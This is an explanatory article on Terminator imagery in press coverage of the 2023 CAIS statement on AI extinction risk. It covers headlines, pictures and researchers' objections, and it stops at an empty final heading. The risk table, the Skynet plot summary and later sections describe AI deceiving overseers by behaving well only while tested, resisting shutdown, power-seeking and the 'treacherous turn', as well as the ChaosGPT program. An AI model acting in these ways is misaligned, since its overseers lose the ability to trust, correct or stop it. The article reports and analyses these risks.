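# Terminator imagery in press coverage of the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk

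## What did the statement say, and what happens in the Terminator films?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on the risk that artificial intelligence could lead to human extinction. Hundreds of people signed it, including the heads of several companies building the most advanced systems. Reporting on AI was already known for borrowing from the Terminator films, a series that began in 1984. In the films, a military computer system called Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends out the Terminator, a killing machine in human shape.

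Terminator imagery can be a still from one of the films, a picture of a lookalike robot, or a written mention of the Terminator or Skynet. It does not include generic white robots from stock libraries or frightening headlines that don't refer to the films. A frightening headline about the statement may only repeat what the signatories said, while a still from one of the films adds something they did not say.

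### The statement and its signatories

The 2023 statement reads in full, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It contains no account of how extinction might happen, no date and no proposal for reducing the risk.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) explained the statement's purpose in a short preamble on its *Statement on AI Risk* page. People were already discussing a wide range of AI risks, CAIS wrote, but found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones, and the statement aimed to "overcome this obstacle and open up discussion". CAIS also wanted experts who took these risks seriously to know how many others did too. Dan Hendrycks, its executive director, thought that even people in the field believed there were only "a handful of doomers", and that many more had worries they shared only in private.

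Roose (2023) reported the same day, in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks, also signed. The third winner that year, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed.

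The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. The signatories it listed included the standard AI textbook's authors, AI professors from Chinese universities, a former president of Estonia, and academics who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. CAIS confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. Its web page sorts the names into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and lists Altman under "Other Notable Figures" with Bill Gates and a US congressman.

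Hendrycks told Roose that CAIS kept the statement to 22 words because pushing a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". He hoped to unite people who shared a general worry but might disagree about the particular risks or remedies. A week later, the Columbia Journalism Review said more bluntly that the signatories kept it short because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it.

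In March, two months before the CAIS statement, the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed, but few of them came from the leading laboratories. The CAIS statement asked for much less, and the laboratories' chief executives signed it. That fits Hendrycks's explanation, although the executives would probably have balked at a call to stop their own work, however brief.

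The March letter also contained an image reporters could use. It raised the question of whether to build "non-human minds" that might one day outnumber and replace people. BBC News' *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* contrasted that line with the brevity of the new statement. The May sentence doesn't mention minds, machines or robots. CAIS used the atomic bomb as the image in its press release. The headline described a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is stronger than the sentence's own "alongside". The release also quoted Robert Oppenheimer, and in it Hendrycks called for the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the bomb existed.

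### The dangers CAIS listed

Reporters who wanted to know how AI might cause a catastrophe had to look elsewhere on the CAIS website, where CAIS listed eight routes. DigitalRosh's *8 Examples of AI Risk* later condensed them. The eight routes closely follow a list that Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) had drawn up for other researchers in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. Hendrycks and Mazeika called the hazards "speculative" and acknowledged that people often think extinction from AI is improbable.

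The right-hand column below separates misuse, where people use AI to do harm, from loss of control, where an AI system pursues its own course and people cannot correct or stop it.

| Route | How the harm would come about | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | People turn AI to destructive ends, for example by using drug-discovery software to design chemical weapons | Misuse |
| Misinformation | A flood of false or manipulative material leaves a society unable to reason and decide together | Mostly misuse |
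| Value lock-in | A small group uses AI for surveillance and censorship, and fixes its own values in place | Mostly misuse |
| Enfeeblement | People hand over so many tasks that they can no longer run their own affairs | Neither, quite |
| Proxy gaming | A system pursues a faulty measure of what people wanted, at the expense of the thing itself | Loss of control |
| Emergent goals | A more capable system develops aims that nobody planned, such as self-preservation | Loss of control |
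| Deception | A system misleads its overseers, for example by behaving well only while they are testing it | Loss of control |
| Power-seeking | A system gathers power because power helps with almost any goal | Loss of control |

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) did not sort the eight risks in this way at the time, but most of the labels agree with its later page, *AI Risk*. That page puts propaganda, surveillance and engineered pandemics under "malicious use", and proxy gaming, power-seeking and deception under "rogue AIs". Enfeeblement does not fit neatly into either category, because it can happen without anyone intending it or any system rebelling. The page treats it as a product of economic competition, in which companies keep replacing workers until people depend on AI for basic needs. Value lock-in can also happen without anyone intending harm, since Hendrycks and Mazeika allow for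 groups that get stuck in a bad arrangement.

Even weaponisation can involve both deliberate and unintended harm. Business Insider's *An AI safety expert outlined a range of speculative doomsday scenarios* (2023), which went through the eight hazards six weeks before the statement, picked out an automated system for military retaliation that "could rapidly escalate and give rise to a major war". A government would install such a system deliberately but would not have chosen the resulting war.

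BBC News listed only four of the eight risks in its report on the statement: weaponisation, misinformation, enfeeblement, and value lock-in, which it described as power concentrated in fewer hands. It left out all four loss-of-control routes, so its list did not explain how software could escape its makers' control. Hendrycks gave a shorter list in an email to CBS MoneyWatch, which Bova relayed in *Entrepreneur*. He mentioned bioweapons, misinformation and a growing dependence on AI that would make shutting it down at least disruptive.

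The BBC's list did contain one film. To explain enfeeblement, CAIS had referred to *WALL-E*, the 2008 animation in which people have grown helpless aboard a spaceship where machines do everything for them. So CAIS was willing to use a film to make a point about extinction risk, though it chose one without rampaging killer robots.

### Skynet and the Terminator

In the first Terminator film, the United States entrusts its entire defence to Skynet, a computer network. Skynet becomes superintelligent, decides that all humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war. The survivors fight its robot army for decades, and by 2029, led by John Connor, they are close to victory.

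Skynet then sends a Terminator back to 1984 to kill Connor's mother, Sarah, before she can have him. This Terminator, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, is an android that Bangor University's *The Terminator at 40* (2024) describes as almost indistinguishable from a person, only stronger, more agile and more intelligent. The resistance sends a soldier after it to protect Sarah, and the chase takes up most of the film.

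The sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), explains how the conflict began. Skynet learns rapidly and becomes self-aware, and its frightened operators try to shut it down. It responds by launching missiles at Russia, knowing that the counter-attack will devastate the United States, and three billion people die within a day.

The films have two quite different machines. Skynet is software that people lose control of. They give it a job, it acts against them, and they fail to switch it off. The Terminator is a robot body, a weapon that serves whoever sets its task. It does what Skynet sent it to do and never escapes Skynet's control. In the second film, a Terminator of the same model protects John Connor because the resistance has reprogrammed it.

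The AI and the robot also differ in how much damage they do. The BFI's *The Terminator came to me in a dream* correctly puts the catastrophe first, describing an AI that starts a nuclear war "and then sends a robot assassin" back through time. The war needs missiles and a computer with authority to fire them, and it would have happened even if no one had ever built a machine with a human face.

The first Terminator film focuses on the killer robot more than on Skynet, the rogue computer. The BBC's *How 1984's The Terminator predicted our AI fears*, an article for the film's fortieth anniversary, noted that characters say the word "Skynet" only twice. Like Skynet, earlier fictional computers that turned on people, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had no bodies. James Cameron, the director, paired the rogue computer with a killer robot.

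The BBC article also noted that the two films give different reasons for Skynet's attack. In the first, Skynet takes its defensive job too far and classes all of humanity as the enemy. In the second, it acts to save itself. The first motive is somewhat like proxy gaming on the CAIS list, and the second is somewhat like an emergent goal of self-preservation. Both versions begin with the sort of automated military command that CAIS counted under weaponisation. The Terminator robot is much harder to match to the list. Weaponisation is the nearest entry, but CAIS's example there was a chemical weapon, which doesn't need a robot to deliver it.

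A newspaper writer can mention Skynet in half a sentence to mean software that its operators cannot turn off, but Skynet has no physical form for a picture editor to show. According to the BBC, editors use the chrome skull of the T-800, the Terminator's model name. Such a still shows the weapon but not the system that its operators could not turn off, and the later dispute about whether the imagery is accurate is largely about this omission.

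### Terminator pictures before 2023

The press was already using Terminator pictures in AI coverage before the 2023 statement. The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators* quotes an interview with The Verge in which LeCun recalled a time when every press article about AI came with a picture of the Terminator. "It was always Terminator, 100 percent," he said. LeCun, then running Facebook's AI research laboratory, disliked the pictures, so he was probably expressing exasperation rather than giving a literal figure. He also thought the practice was already declining.

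Outlets were still using Terminator images in 2019, when BBC News' *Why Terminator*, written for the release of another sequel, reported many stories about fairly small technical advances illustrated with stills from the films. *AI = shiny humanoid robots*, on the website AI Myths, called Terminator images "ubiquitous" and listed them separately from the white humanoids that stock libraries sell.

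In June 2022 Google suspended an engineer, Blake Lemoine, who had published his conversations with LaMDA, the company's system for building chatbots. He believed that LaMDA was sentient and could think and feel like a seven- or eight-year-old child. Google and outside experts rejected the idea. LaMDA produced text and had no body, but Chubb and Çetin wrote on a London School of Economics blog soon afterwards that outlets across the media had illustrated the story with pictures of a robot uprising, and that "most commonly these were of the Terminator".

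They give no count, and both advise Better Images of AI, a project that exists to replace such pictures, so they were not neutral observers. Their account is still the most specific evidence of Terminator pictures on a single big AI story before the statement. But the text of DW's *Google's 'sentient' AI* (2022) told the story through HAL, *Westworld*, *Blade Runner* and *Short Circuit*, and never mentioned the Terminator.

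The Terminator also appeared in the wording of headlines. In January 2018 the Daily Express ran one containing the words "TERMINATOR killers 20 years away" (capitals in the original). The University of Manchester's *Media coverage* log lists it because the article featured a robotics expert.

Headlines about AI could also be alarming without mentioning the films. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a mild open letter about research priorities for making AI "robust and beneficial". Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused CNET and the BBC of turning it into a call to save humanity from machines. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had worked on the letter, said its purpose was partly to calm such talk. After Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, the magazine conceded that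 it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. Even so, the letter's strongest warning was a reference to "potential pitfalls", and headline writers added the doom. They didn't have to add it in May 2023, because the statement itself used the word "extinction".

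## How did news outlets headline and illustrate the statement?

Most outlets used the statement's word "extinction" in their headlines. Roose's headline in the New York Times put "Risk of Extinction" in quotation marks and attributed the warning to industry leaders. The Daily Beast's *AI Industry Leaders Issue Stark Warning on ‘Risk of Extinction’* and the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quoted the same three words. BBC News used a headline about experts warning that AI "could lead to extinction". The bluntest headline from a big outlet was the Associated Press' *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023), which used neither "could" nor "risk".

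These headlines are alarming, but they don't mention films or robots. They still surprised Bruce Schneier, a security expert who had signed the statement. Max Tegmark, another signatory and the president of the Future of Life Institute, was pleased with the word "extinction". "Our letter mainstreamed pausing, this mainstreams extinction," he said in SBS's *AI could lead to extinction of humanity*.

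A few outlets added their own adjectives, as in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023), which also followed the quoted sentence with "Yikes".

### "Alongside" becomes "as bad as"

Headline writers changed the comparison with nuclear war more than they changed the word "extinction". The statement puts AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war as a matter for global priority, which leaves open whether the three are equally likely or equally bad. Many headlines removed that ambiguity. *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023), a report for Fortune, described the risk as "on par with" pandemics and nuclear warfare. Newsio's *Artificial intelligence is similar extinction risk as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023), apparently a copy of a Sky News story, called the risks "similar", and *AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn* (Cuthbertson,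 2023) called them the same. The headline of *AI experts warn it risks extinction of humanity*, in Ireland's Business Post, goes on to say that AI should be "treated like nuclear weapons". Like the statement, this is a claim about what to do, but the signatories had mentioned nuclear war, not nuclear weapons.

The journalists had some excuse for changing "alongside" to "on a par", because the Center for AI Safety had already done so in the headline of its own press release. They may have copied that headline, or they may have made the slip on their own. It is an easy one to make, and Roose also makes it in his opening sentence.

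The press departed much further from the release in whom it presented as giving the warning. CAIS's headline began "Top AI Scientists Warn", and its first sentence named Hinton and Bengio before any executive. The New York Times and the Daily Beast wrote of "industry leaders" instead, and Fortune opened its headline with Altman's name. *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'* (Zahn, 2023), a report for ABC News in the United States, used a term that could cover both scientists and executives. A reader who saw only the headlines could easily have concluded that some companies were warning about their own product.

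Suspicion of the statement led some outlets to mock it in their headlines. PC Gamer's was "AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry before all human life is extinguished by the AI industry". Popular Science's headline suggested that "Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning" might be "more of the same hype". The Los Angeles Times used a neutral headline but included the suspicion in its article, which reported a technology writer's complaint that CAIS's funding was opaque and recalled the paper's own columnist's argument that apocalyptic talk helped someone in Altman's position market his product.

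### The British papers of 31 May

Three British national newspapers led their front pages with the statement the next morning. The Daily Mail's headline was "A.I. 'could wipe out humanity'", the i's was "AI creators fear the extinction of humanity", and the Times' was "AI pioneers fear extinction", according to BBC News' review of the front pages, *'Covid cover-up' and 'AI extinction fears'*. In smaller type, the Times reported that AI posed a threat as great as nuclear war or a pandemic unless governments regulated it, according to Guernsey Press' *What the papers say*.

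The main rival story that day was a row over Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages, which led the Guardian, the Telegraph and the Mirror. The Sun led on a television presenter, the Daily Star on a beluga whale that might have been a Russian spy, and Metro on a teacher who had lost his job. The Daily Express, which had printed "TERMINATOR" in capitals in 2018, led on civil servants threatening to strike over migrants. So several of the papers where a reader might most expect a killer robot did not lead on the statement, though any of them could have covered it inside or online.

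The Mail's front page was the most frightening of the three. Allen's article, *A.I. 'could wipe out humanity'*, carried the line "Threat 'as bad as nuclear war'" below its main headline. Neither quoted phrase comes from the statement, and nobody Allen quotes uses either. British papers often put single quotation marks round a paraphrase to show that the claim is somebody else's. Regular readers know this convention, but others could well have thought that the signatories had written those words.

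The article underneath is calmer and mentions no films or robots. Allen wrote that the greater worry was chemical weapons developed with AI or war set off by fake news, both forms of misuse. She gave less space to loss of control, mentioning it in a line on Elon Musk's fear that AI systems might compete with humanity. She also recalled Blake Lemoine and his supposedly sentient chatbot when discussing concerns about machines with something like a mind. The piece closes with two sceptics, one of whom, Oscar Maldonado of the University of Surrey, thought the danger lay in what people do to each other with AI.

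One British newspaper, the Independent (2023), did mention robots in a headline, telling readers of its 31 May edition that they could wipe humans out. The wording survives only in the web address of a digital newsstand's copy, which is weaker evidence than a photograph of the page. The article ran inside the paper, since the front page that day was about the WhatsApp row. Cuthbertson's online version shares at least two paragraphs with the printed one, but it has a plainer headline and doesn't mention robots. The closest it comes is a line about AI in warfare, with chemical weapons and aerial combat as the examples. Someone preparing the print edition probably added the robots, as reporters seldom write their own headlines.

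Press coverage had already linked extinction warnings with robots and *The Terminator* four months before CAIS published its statement. Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, had told British MPs that "superhuman AI" carried a particular risk because "it could kill everyone". *Robots could drive humanity to extinction* (2023), a story by the entertainment agency BANG Bizarre that ran in the Jamaica Gleaner, opened by comparing the danger to the film.

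### The pictures

Sam Altman's face was the most common illustration. Photographers had recently taken pictures of him at a Senate hearing on 16 May and in London eight days later. The Associated Press sent out the story with Grant's London photograph, *Britain Altman AI*. The public radio station WHYY illustrated *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* with a picture of a laptop showing ChatGPT's welcome screen.

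A minority of outlets used images from fiction or stock libraries. AppleInsider's *AI could lead humanity to extinction if not controlled, claims experts* used a picture of HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, captioned with a slightly garbled version of HAL's best-known line. *Artificial Intelligence Leaders* (Torres), a piece for the marketing-technology site CMSWire, used a stock image of a humanoid robot's face. *Are AI luminaries too freaked out by their creation?* (Wright, 2023) used a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Ars Technica used an AI-generated picture of AI taking over the world.

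| Outlet | Wording of the headline | Main picture |
|---|---|---|
| BBC News | "could lead to extinction, experts warn" | A protester outside the London event at which Altman spoke |
| Associated Press | "threatens extinction, experts say" | Altman speaking in London |
| Los Angeles Times | "Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction'" | Altman waiting to speak at the Senate hearing |
| Bove, Fortune | "on par with pandemics and nuclear warfare" | Altman |
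| The Daily Beast | "Stark Warning on 'Risk of Extinction'" | Altman testifying to the Senate |
| SBS, Australia | "could lead to extinction of humanity" | Altman speaking into a microphone |
| Business Post, Ireland | "should be treated like nuclear weapons" | Altman |
| WHYY | "a risk of extinction from AI" | ChatGPT on a laptop |
| AppleInsider | "could lead humanity to extinction if not controlled" | HAL 9000 |
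| Torres, CMSWire | "AI Threatens Human Existence" | A humanoid robot's face, from a stock library |

Six of the ten show Altman, one shows a generic robot, and one shows HAL. None shows a Terminator, and no other news report of the statement is known to have led with a Terminator image. HAL, a machine that its crew cannot control, fits CAIS's loss-of-control risks better than a Terminator would.

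The ten examples are a sample of what survives online, so they can't be used to estimate percentages for the coverage as a whole. They also over-represent American outlets and news organisations with well-kept archives. Searches for stills from the Terminator films in MailOnline, the Sun, the Mirror, Metro, the Daily Star, the Daily Express, the New York Post and Sky News found none. But the searches also found hardly any of those outlets' own pages on the statement, so they are weak evidence of what the tabloids did.

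Stored copies often keep an article's words but lose its pictures. This happened to copies of Roose's article, to the Newsio repost and to a report by the technology site TechSpot. Other pages keep a photographer's credit but don't describe the photograph. A tabloid could therefore have run a Terminator still at the top of a web page on 30 May without leaving evidence that is easy to find now. The big agencies and broadcasters are much less likely to have used one, since most of their pictures are still available.

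### The Terminator in words

Spoken and written references to the films are easier to document. The one with the largest audience was probably on NBC's breakfast programme *Today*, which Torres said had around three million viewers. The presenter Craig Melvin read out the statement, and the technology correspondent Jacob Ward spoke of a fear that AI might end up "slipping the bonds of human command". Ward called this outcome theoretical and some way off, and added that everyone could agree that "being enslaved by robots is a bad thing". When Melvin asked how it might happen, Ward answered that the science-fiction version was "the Terminator scenario", and that this was what people worried about in the broader sense.

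Melvin had asked for a mechanism, and Ward named a film. Ward was on live television and had been careful a moment before, so it would be harsh to make too much of this. Still, the eight routes on CAIS's website would have been a better answer, and viewers who knew nothing else about the statement now associated it with a robot. Torres agreed, writing that if people had not been worrying about the Terminator before, "they probably are now". She then made her own Skynet joke about a cyborg from Cyberdyne Systems, the company in the films, before turning to weaponisation and chemical weapons.

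Some writers treated the films as a warning that the industry had ignored. LEVEL's *AI Leaders and Academics Decide, Way Too Late* asked whether *Terminator 2* had not done enough to discourage scientists from "creating SKYNET for real", and also mentioned *I, Robot*. In *Is AI future closer than originally thought?*, Linert (2023), an Ohio newspaper editor with no taste for action films or science fiction, used the first *Terminator* film to introduce the subject to readers who might not follow technology. She described how her future husband had made her watch it on television, and explained the plot before discussing the statement.

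The most apt reference came in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), in which Mike Laws interviewed John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine that sets the Doomsday Clock. Laws asked whether the Bulletin saw AI as a danger mainly through automated weapons or as a threat in its own right, and he apologised for having Skynet in mind. The comparison suits the question because Skynet is both an automated weapons system and a threat in its own right.

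Mecklin said the board that sets the clock did discuss the automation of weapons and their command systems. He added that scientists and policy experts differed widely on whether superintelligence "à la Skynet" would ever arrive, and how soon. When Laws asked for his favourite film about the end of the world, Mecklin chose *Fail Safe*, a 1964 drama without robots in which a technical fault sends American bombers to attack Moscow.

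Critics of the statement also mentioned Skynet. The Algorithmic Bridge's *What You May Have Missed #30*, a newsletter that collected reactions, quotes the linguist Emily Bender saying that people should be concerned about the real harms companies do in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet". No one at CAIS had mentioned Skynet. Bender used the name as shorthand for a fear she considered fanciful, but doing so also links the statement to the film for readers who had not made the connection. A count of Terminator references would therefore include both people who found the comparison frightening and people who found it silly.

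Other writers did not use the Terminator. TechSpot, like BBC News, borrowed a reference to *WALL-E* from CAIS. A TechRadar columnist complained about hysterical language and worried that frightened consumers would storm Dr Frankenstein's castle. The same column said the statement depicted runaway AI "already plotting our demise", though the 22-word statement does not describe this.

By the end of June, journalists were writing about the image itself. *Will AI really destroy humanity?*, Boyle's explainer for the news agency AFP, called Schwarzenegger's cyborg "a seductive image, particularly for the media", and reported that experts had dismissed the idea. Boyle did not name the statement, and referred only to warnings "coming from all angles". The article also described less cinematic possibilities, citing an experiment in which scientists used a drug-discovery system to look for harmful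 molecules and got 40,000 candidates in under six hours.

Outlets that republished AFP's explainer could choose their own illustrations. Digital Journal put a photograph of a robot at London's Barbican Centre above the text, which includes a warning about the appeal of robot pictures. Inquirer Technology published the same text on 27 June as *Will AI really destroy humanity?*, with an AI logo.

### The "rogue drone" story

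Another story that week, which resembled the plot of the Terminator films, also drew references to Skynet. On 1 and 2 June, several mainstream outlets wrongly reported that an AI-controlled drone had killed its operator in a simulated US Air Force test. No such simulation had taken place. An Air Force officer had described a thought experiment, and a blog post had presented it as a real event.

Fast Company Middle East's *POV*, a column on the failings of AI journalism, treats coverage of the drone and the statement as separate mistakes from the same tiring week, along with a false report that Japan had just exempted AI companies from copyright. It complains that reporters let the statement's signatories deliver "schlocky science fiction, unchallenged, on television". It does not suggest that anyone had merged the drone and statement stories, and no news report that did so has turned up,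 although the drone coverage was searched much less thoroughly. A Skynet headline from the first days of June may therefore have nothing to do with CAIS, and it counts as coverage of the statement only if its text mentions it.

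## What did researchers say the imagery got wrong, and were they right?

Researchers complained about Terminator imagery for years before the statement and again after it, but for different reasons. Some had signed the statement and thought the films made a real danger look silly. Others thought the idea of the danger came from the films, so researchers who said that AI is nothing like the Terminator could mean nearly opposite things depending on which group they belonged to.

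Researchers made three complaints about the imagery. The first is that a dangerous AI would be software, not a metal skeleton with a gun. The second is that an AI needn't be conscious or hateful to do harm. The third is that an AI takeover is fiction, with or without robots.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, which was online years before the statement, describes a typical misleading article as having a headline about Stephen Hawking and the rise of robots, and a picture of an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. The institute identified three separate misconceptions in such articles, about consciousness, evil and robots. It did not consider takeover a misconception, because it thought people might lose control to a more intelligent system.

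### Objections from people who signed

David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped push for the statement, took much the same view. He told Associated Press reporter O'Brien that some scientists had kept quiet because they didn't want to seem to suggest AI "consciousness or AI doing something magic". He said an AI system could threaten humanity without being self-aware or setting its own goals. But he did not dismiss takeover as fiction. He said things could go badly in many ways, and that extinction caused by systems "that get out of control" had historically been the most controversial of them.

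Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook and also signed the statement, objected to the pictures. He told Fortson, who profiled him for the Times of London in about 2019, that he refused interviews until the journalist agreed "not to put a Terminator on it". Fortson admitted that a recent review of Russell's book had run with a picture of a Terminator robot anyway.

Russell objected to Terminator imagery partly because it drew attention away from small, cheap autonomous weapons. He was willing to frighten people about those. In 2017 he and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones hunt down student protesters. In *Community Perspective*, Russell recalled a 2016 meeting at West Point, the US military academy. After he and other scientists had warned about cheap autonomous weapons that one person could launch by the million,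 a senior defence official addressed a different worry, replying that his experts saw "no risk of accidentally creating Skynet".

Yoshua Bengio's best-known complaint about the Terminator films dates from 2019, four years before the statement. He told BBC News that they were "really not coherent" with how researchers built AI or would build it in the foreseeable future. He said that the best systems of the day could not have controlled the body of a mouse and that superintelligence was very far off. He was more worried about people abusing AI. In 2023 he signed the statement, and Boyle quoted him telling an event that June, "Once we have machines that have a self-preservation goal, we are in trouble." Bengio may still dislike the films, but this worry is much closer to their plot, since self-preservation is Skynet's motive in the second one.

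Bruce Schneier objected to the headlines, which did not mention the Terminator. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, published two days after the statement, he called the coverage surprising and cited the New York Times and the BBC. He did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, as something "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over".

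The headline writers hardly deserve blame for this. They had repeated the most important word, "extinction", in a sentence Schneier had signed, and he conceded that he should have paid attention to it. He also resolved to stop signing group statements. His post shows that not every signatory believed in the extinction risk. He agreed with three other researchers, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who guessed that most signatories thought runaway AI was "a way off yet".

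### Objections from people who only commented

The Science Media Centre, a British organisation that supplies journalists with expert comment, gathered ten reactions on the day of the statement and published them as *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. Four of them mentioned films, and no two of those made quite the same point.

Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, went furthest. She said the story of an AI that surpasses human intelligence and threatens humanity was familiar from "countless Hollywood blockbuster movies", which made it compelling, but that it was false. She argued that real AI systems were computer programs "that do what they are programmed to do", so the people who made them were responsible.

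Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London agreed that extinction risk deserved discussion, but she thought the worst and most immediate dangers were fake content, lost jobs and lost critical thinking, rather than an AI that turned on people as HAL 9000 does. She illustrated the loss of critical thinking with *WALL-E*, the same film CAIS had used to illustrate enfeeblement.

Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey thought the threat could be real but that "the method might not be quite what we expect". He suggested that AI might displace jobs and disrupt supply chains faster than society could adapt, or that a malicious AI might wreck fragile economies, which would be much simpler than a "Terminator/Skynet Armageddon". His scenarios left out the robots and the nuclear war but kept the idea of a malicious AI, which Krueger and the Future of Life Institute wanted to drop.

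Rogoyski's Surrey colleague Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a lecturer in robotics, was the only one of the four to criticise the headlines. He said that a headline saying AI could cause extinction "immediately brings to mind a terminator-esque AI takeover", but that the document was more realistic and mostly about misuse.

Seven weeks later the BCS, the professional body formerly called the British Computer Society, published an open letter against "AI doom". In it, more than 1,370 signatories declared that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" and would do good if people made the right decisions about it. The Independent noted that the signatories included AI engineers as well as staff of think tanks and public bodies who did not work specifically on AI.

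The letter does not mention any films. Rashik Parmar, the BCS's chief executive and a critic of the warnings, brought them up in his accompanying remarks, saying that AI "won't grow up like The Terminator" and that the signatories did not foresee "evil robot overlords". CAIS had not predicted robot overlords either. Fortune then used the phrase in the headline of a report illustrated with a humanoid robot called Ameca, *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’* (Taylor, 2023).

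### How the Daily Mail cut a complaint about headlines

The Daily Mail published Mendez Maldonado's comment in a form that changed its meaning. In the full six-sentence comment, he says the document is more nuanced than the headlines suggest, mentions the Terminator, and gives examples of misuse, such as drug-discovery AI turned to chemical weapons. He calls the document more an indictment of people's malicious or neglectful use of AI than a warning about AI takeover. He says this distinction matters because other experts have called a takeover unlikely with current technology.

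Allen's article for the Mail quotes only the remark about other experts and the conclusion, run together with no sign of a cut. It leaves out the criticism of headlines and the mention of the Terminator. In the full comment, "it" in the last sentence means the document, but the Mail's version has no document for "it" to refer to, so the sentence reads as Mendez Maldonado's own verdict on the dangers of AI. The Mail put him among scientists who were "more sceptical of the dangers posed". He may well have been one, but his comment was mainly an interpretation of what CAIS had written.

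The Mail also cut the Hollywood line from Aitken's quotation in the same article. Newspapers routinely trim quotations for space, and nothing suggests that the Mail did this to protect its headline. Still, the front page said that AI "could wipe out humanity", and readers did not learn that one of the experts quoted had objected to headlines of that kind. Because the cuts removed both film references, a count of Terminator mentions would make the article look restrained, although the missing mention was a complaint about coverage like the Mail's.

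### Do the complaints fit CAIS's list?

The complaint about the robot body is the best founded. None of CAIS's eight routes to catastrophe requires a humanoid robot. The Future of Life Institute argued that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals differ from ours, would need "merely an internet connection". It could make money on financial markets, and pay people to do physical work or trick them into doing it. Similarly, Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor at Gresham College, asked readers of the Science Media Centre's round-up to imagine superintelligent aliens with internet access, who might design a series of deadly viruses and find a way to have them made. Boyle's explainer, by contrast, had assumed that machines bent on destroying humanity "surely need a physical form".

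But the complaint goes too far if it means that physical machines don't matter. The Center for AI Safety's later page on AI risk discusses drone swarms, the first reported use of a lethal autonomous weapon (a drone in Libya in 2020), and a scenario in which power-seeking systems end up controlling factories. Schneier was worried about AI and robotics because they act on the world physically, and because a single flaw can expose every device of the same kind. Even in the BBC's 2019 article, Neil Lawrence and Joanna Bryson, two academics who disliked Terminator stills in the news, conceded that the film might get people thinking about future wars and autonomous weapons. A small drone would have illustrated some of these concerns better than a chrome skeleton.

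Researchers were also mostly right to object that the imagery gives AI malice and consciousness. CAIS wrote in its entry on deception that a system might deceive people because deception helps it reach its goals, not out of malice. Russell gave Fortson the example of an AI that is asked to cure cancer and, without hating anybody, gives tumours to everyone alive because that is the fastest way to run the trials. The Future of Life Institute compared a superintelligent AI to people who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam but have nothing against the ants. On consciousness, the institute pointed out that a driverless car does the same damage whether or not it feels anything.

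Hilden's *How new science fiction could help us improve AI* quotes Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute as saying that actual AI systems "have no malevolence". That is a fair answer to a picture of an angry robot, but it does not account for what the systems' users might want. About a month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, a developer used it to run ChaosGPT, a program with the stated aim of "destroying humanity". ChaosGPT looked up nuclear weapons and wrote some tweets, and had no means of doing more. CAIS's later page uses it to show that someone could deliberately give an AI system a hateful goal.

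The complaint about takeover does not fit CAIS's list, because four of its eight entries (proxy gaming, emergent goals, deception and power-seeking) describe AI systems acting against the people in charge of them. Hendrycks and Mazeika had matched these four with research meant to address them, such as ways to detect a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well only until it is strong enough to misbehave. Business Insider's headline for its April 2023 summary ended with "power-seeking behavior".

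Mendez Maldonado's reading of the document as mainly a warning about misuse is therefore doubtful. The sentence itself doesn't mention misuse, and Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath complained in the same round-up that its 22 words contained no scenario. Mendez Maldonado must have been thinking of the longer list, and perhaps of only part of it. Readers of BBC News, which left out all four loss-of-control entries, would have got the same impression.

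Aitken described CAIS's position accurately but disagreed with it, and her argument has two weak points. A scenario familiar from films can still be possible, as an asteroid impact is. And a program that does what its makers programmed it to do can still cause a disaster if they gave it the wrong goal, which CAIS called proxy gaming.

Other sceptics pointed to the limits of the technology in 2023. Tony Cohn of the University of Leeds said that language models could not reliably make complex plans or achieve complex goals, and that people still set every system's goals. This was a good reason to think a takeover was not imminent. Hendrycks did not claim that it was, and told O'Brien that nobody was saying ChatGPT caused "these sorts of concerns" at the time.

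### The case that AI risk is like the Terminator

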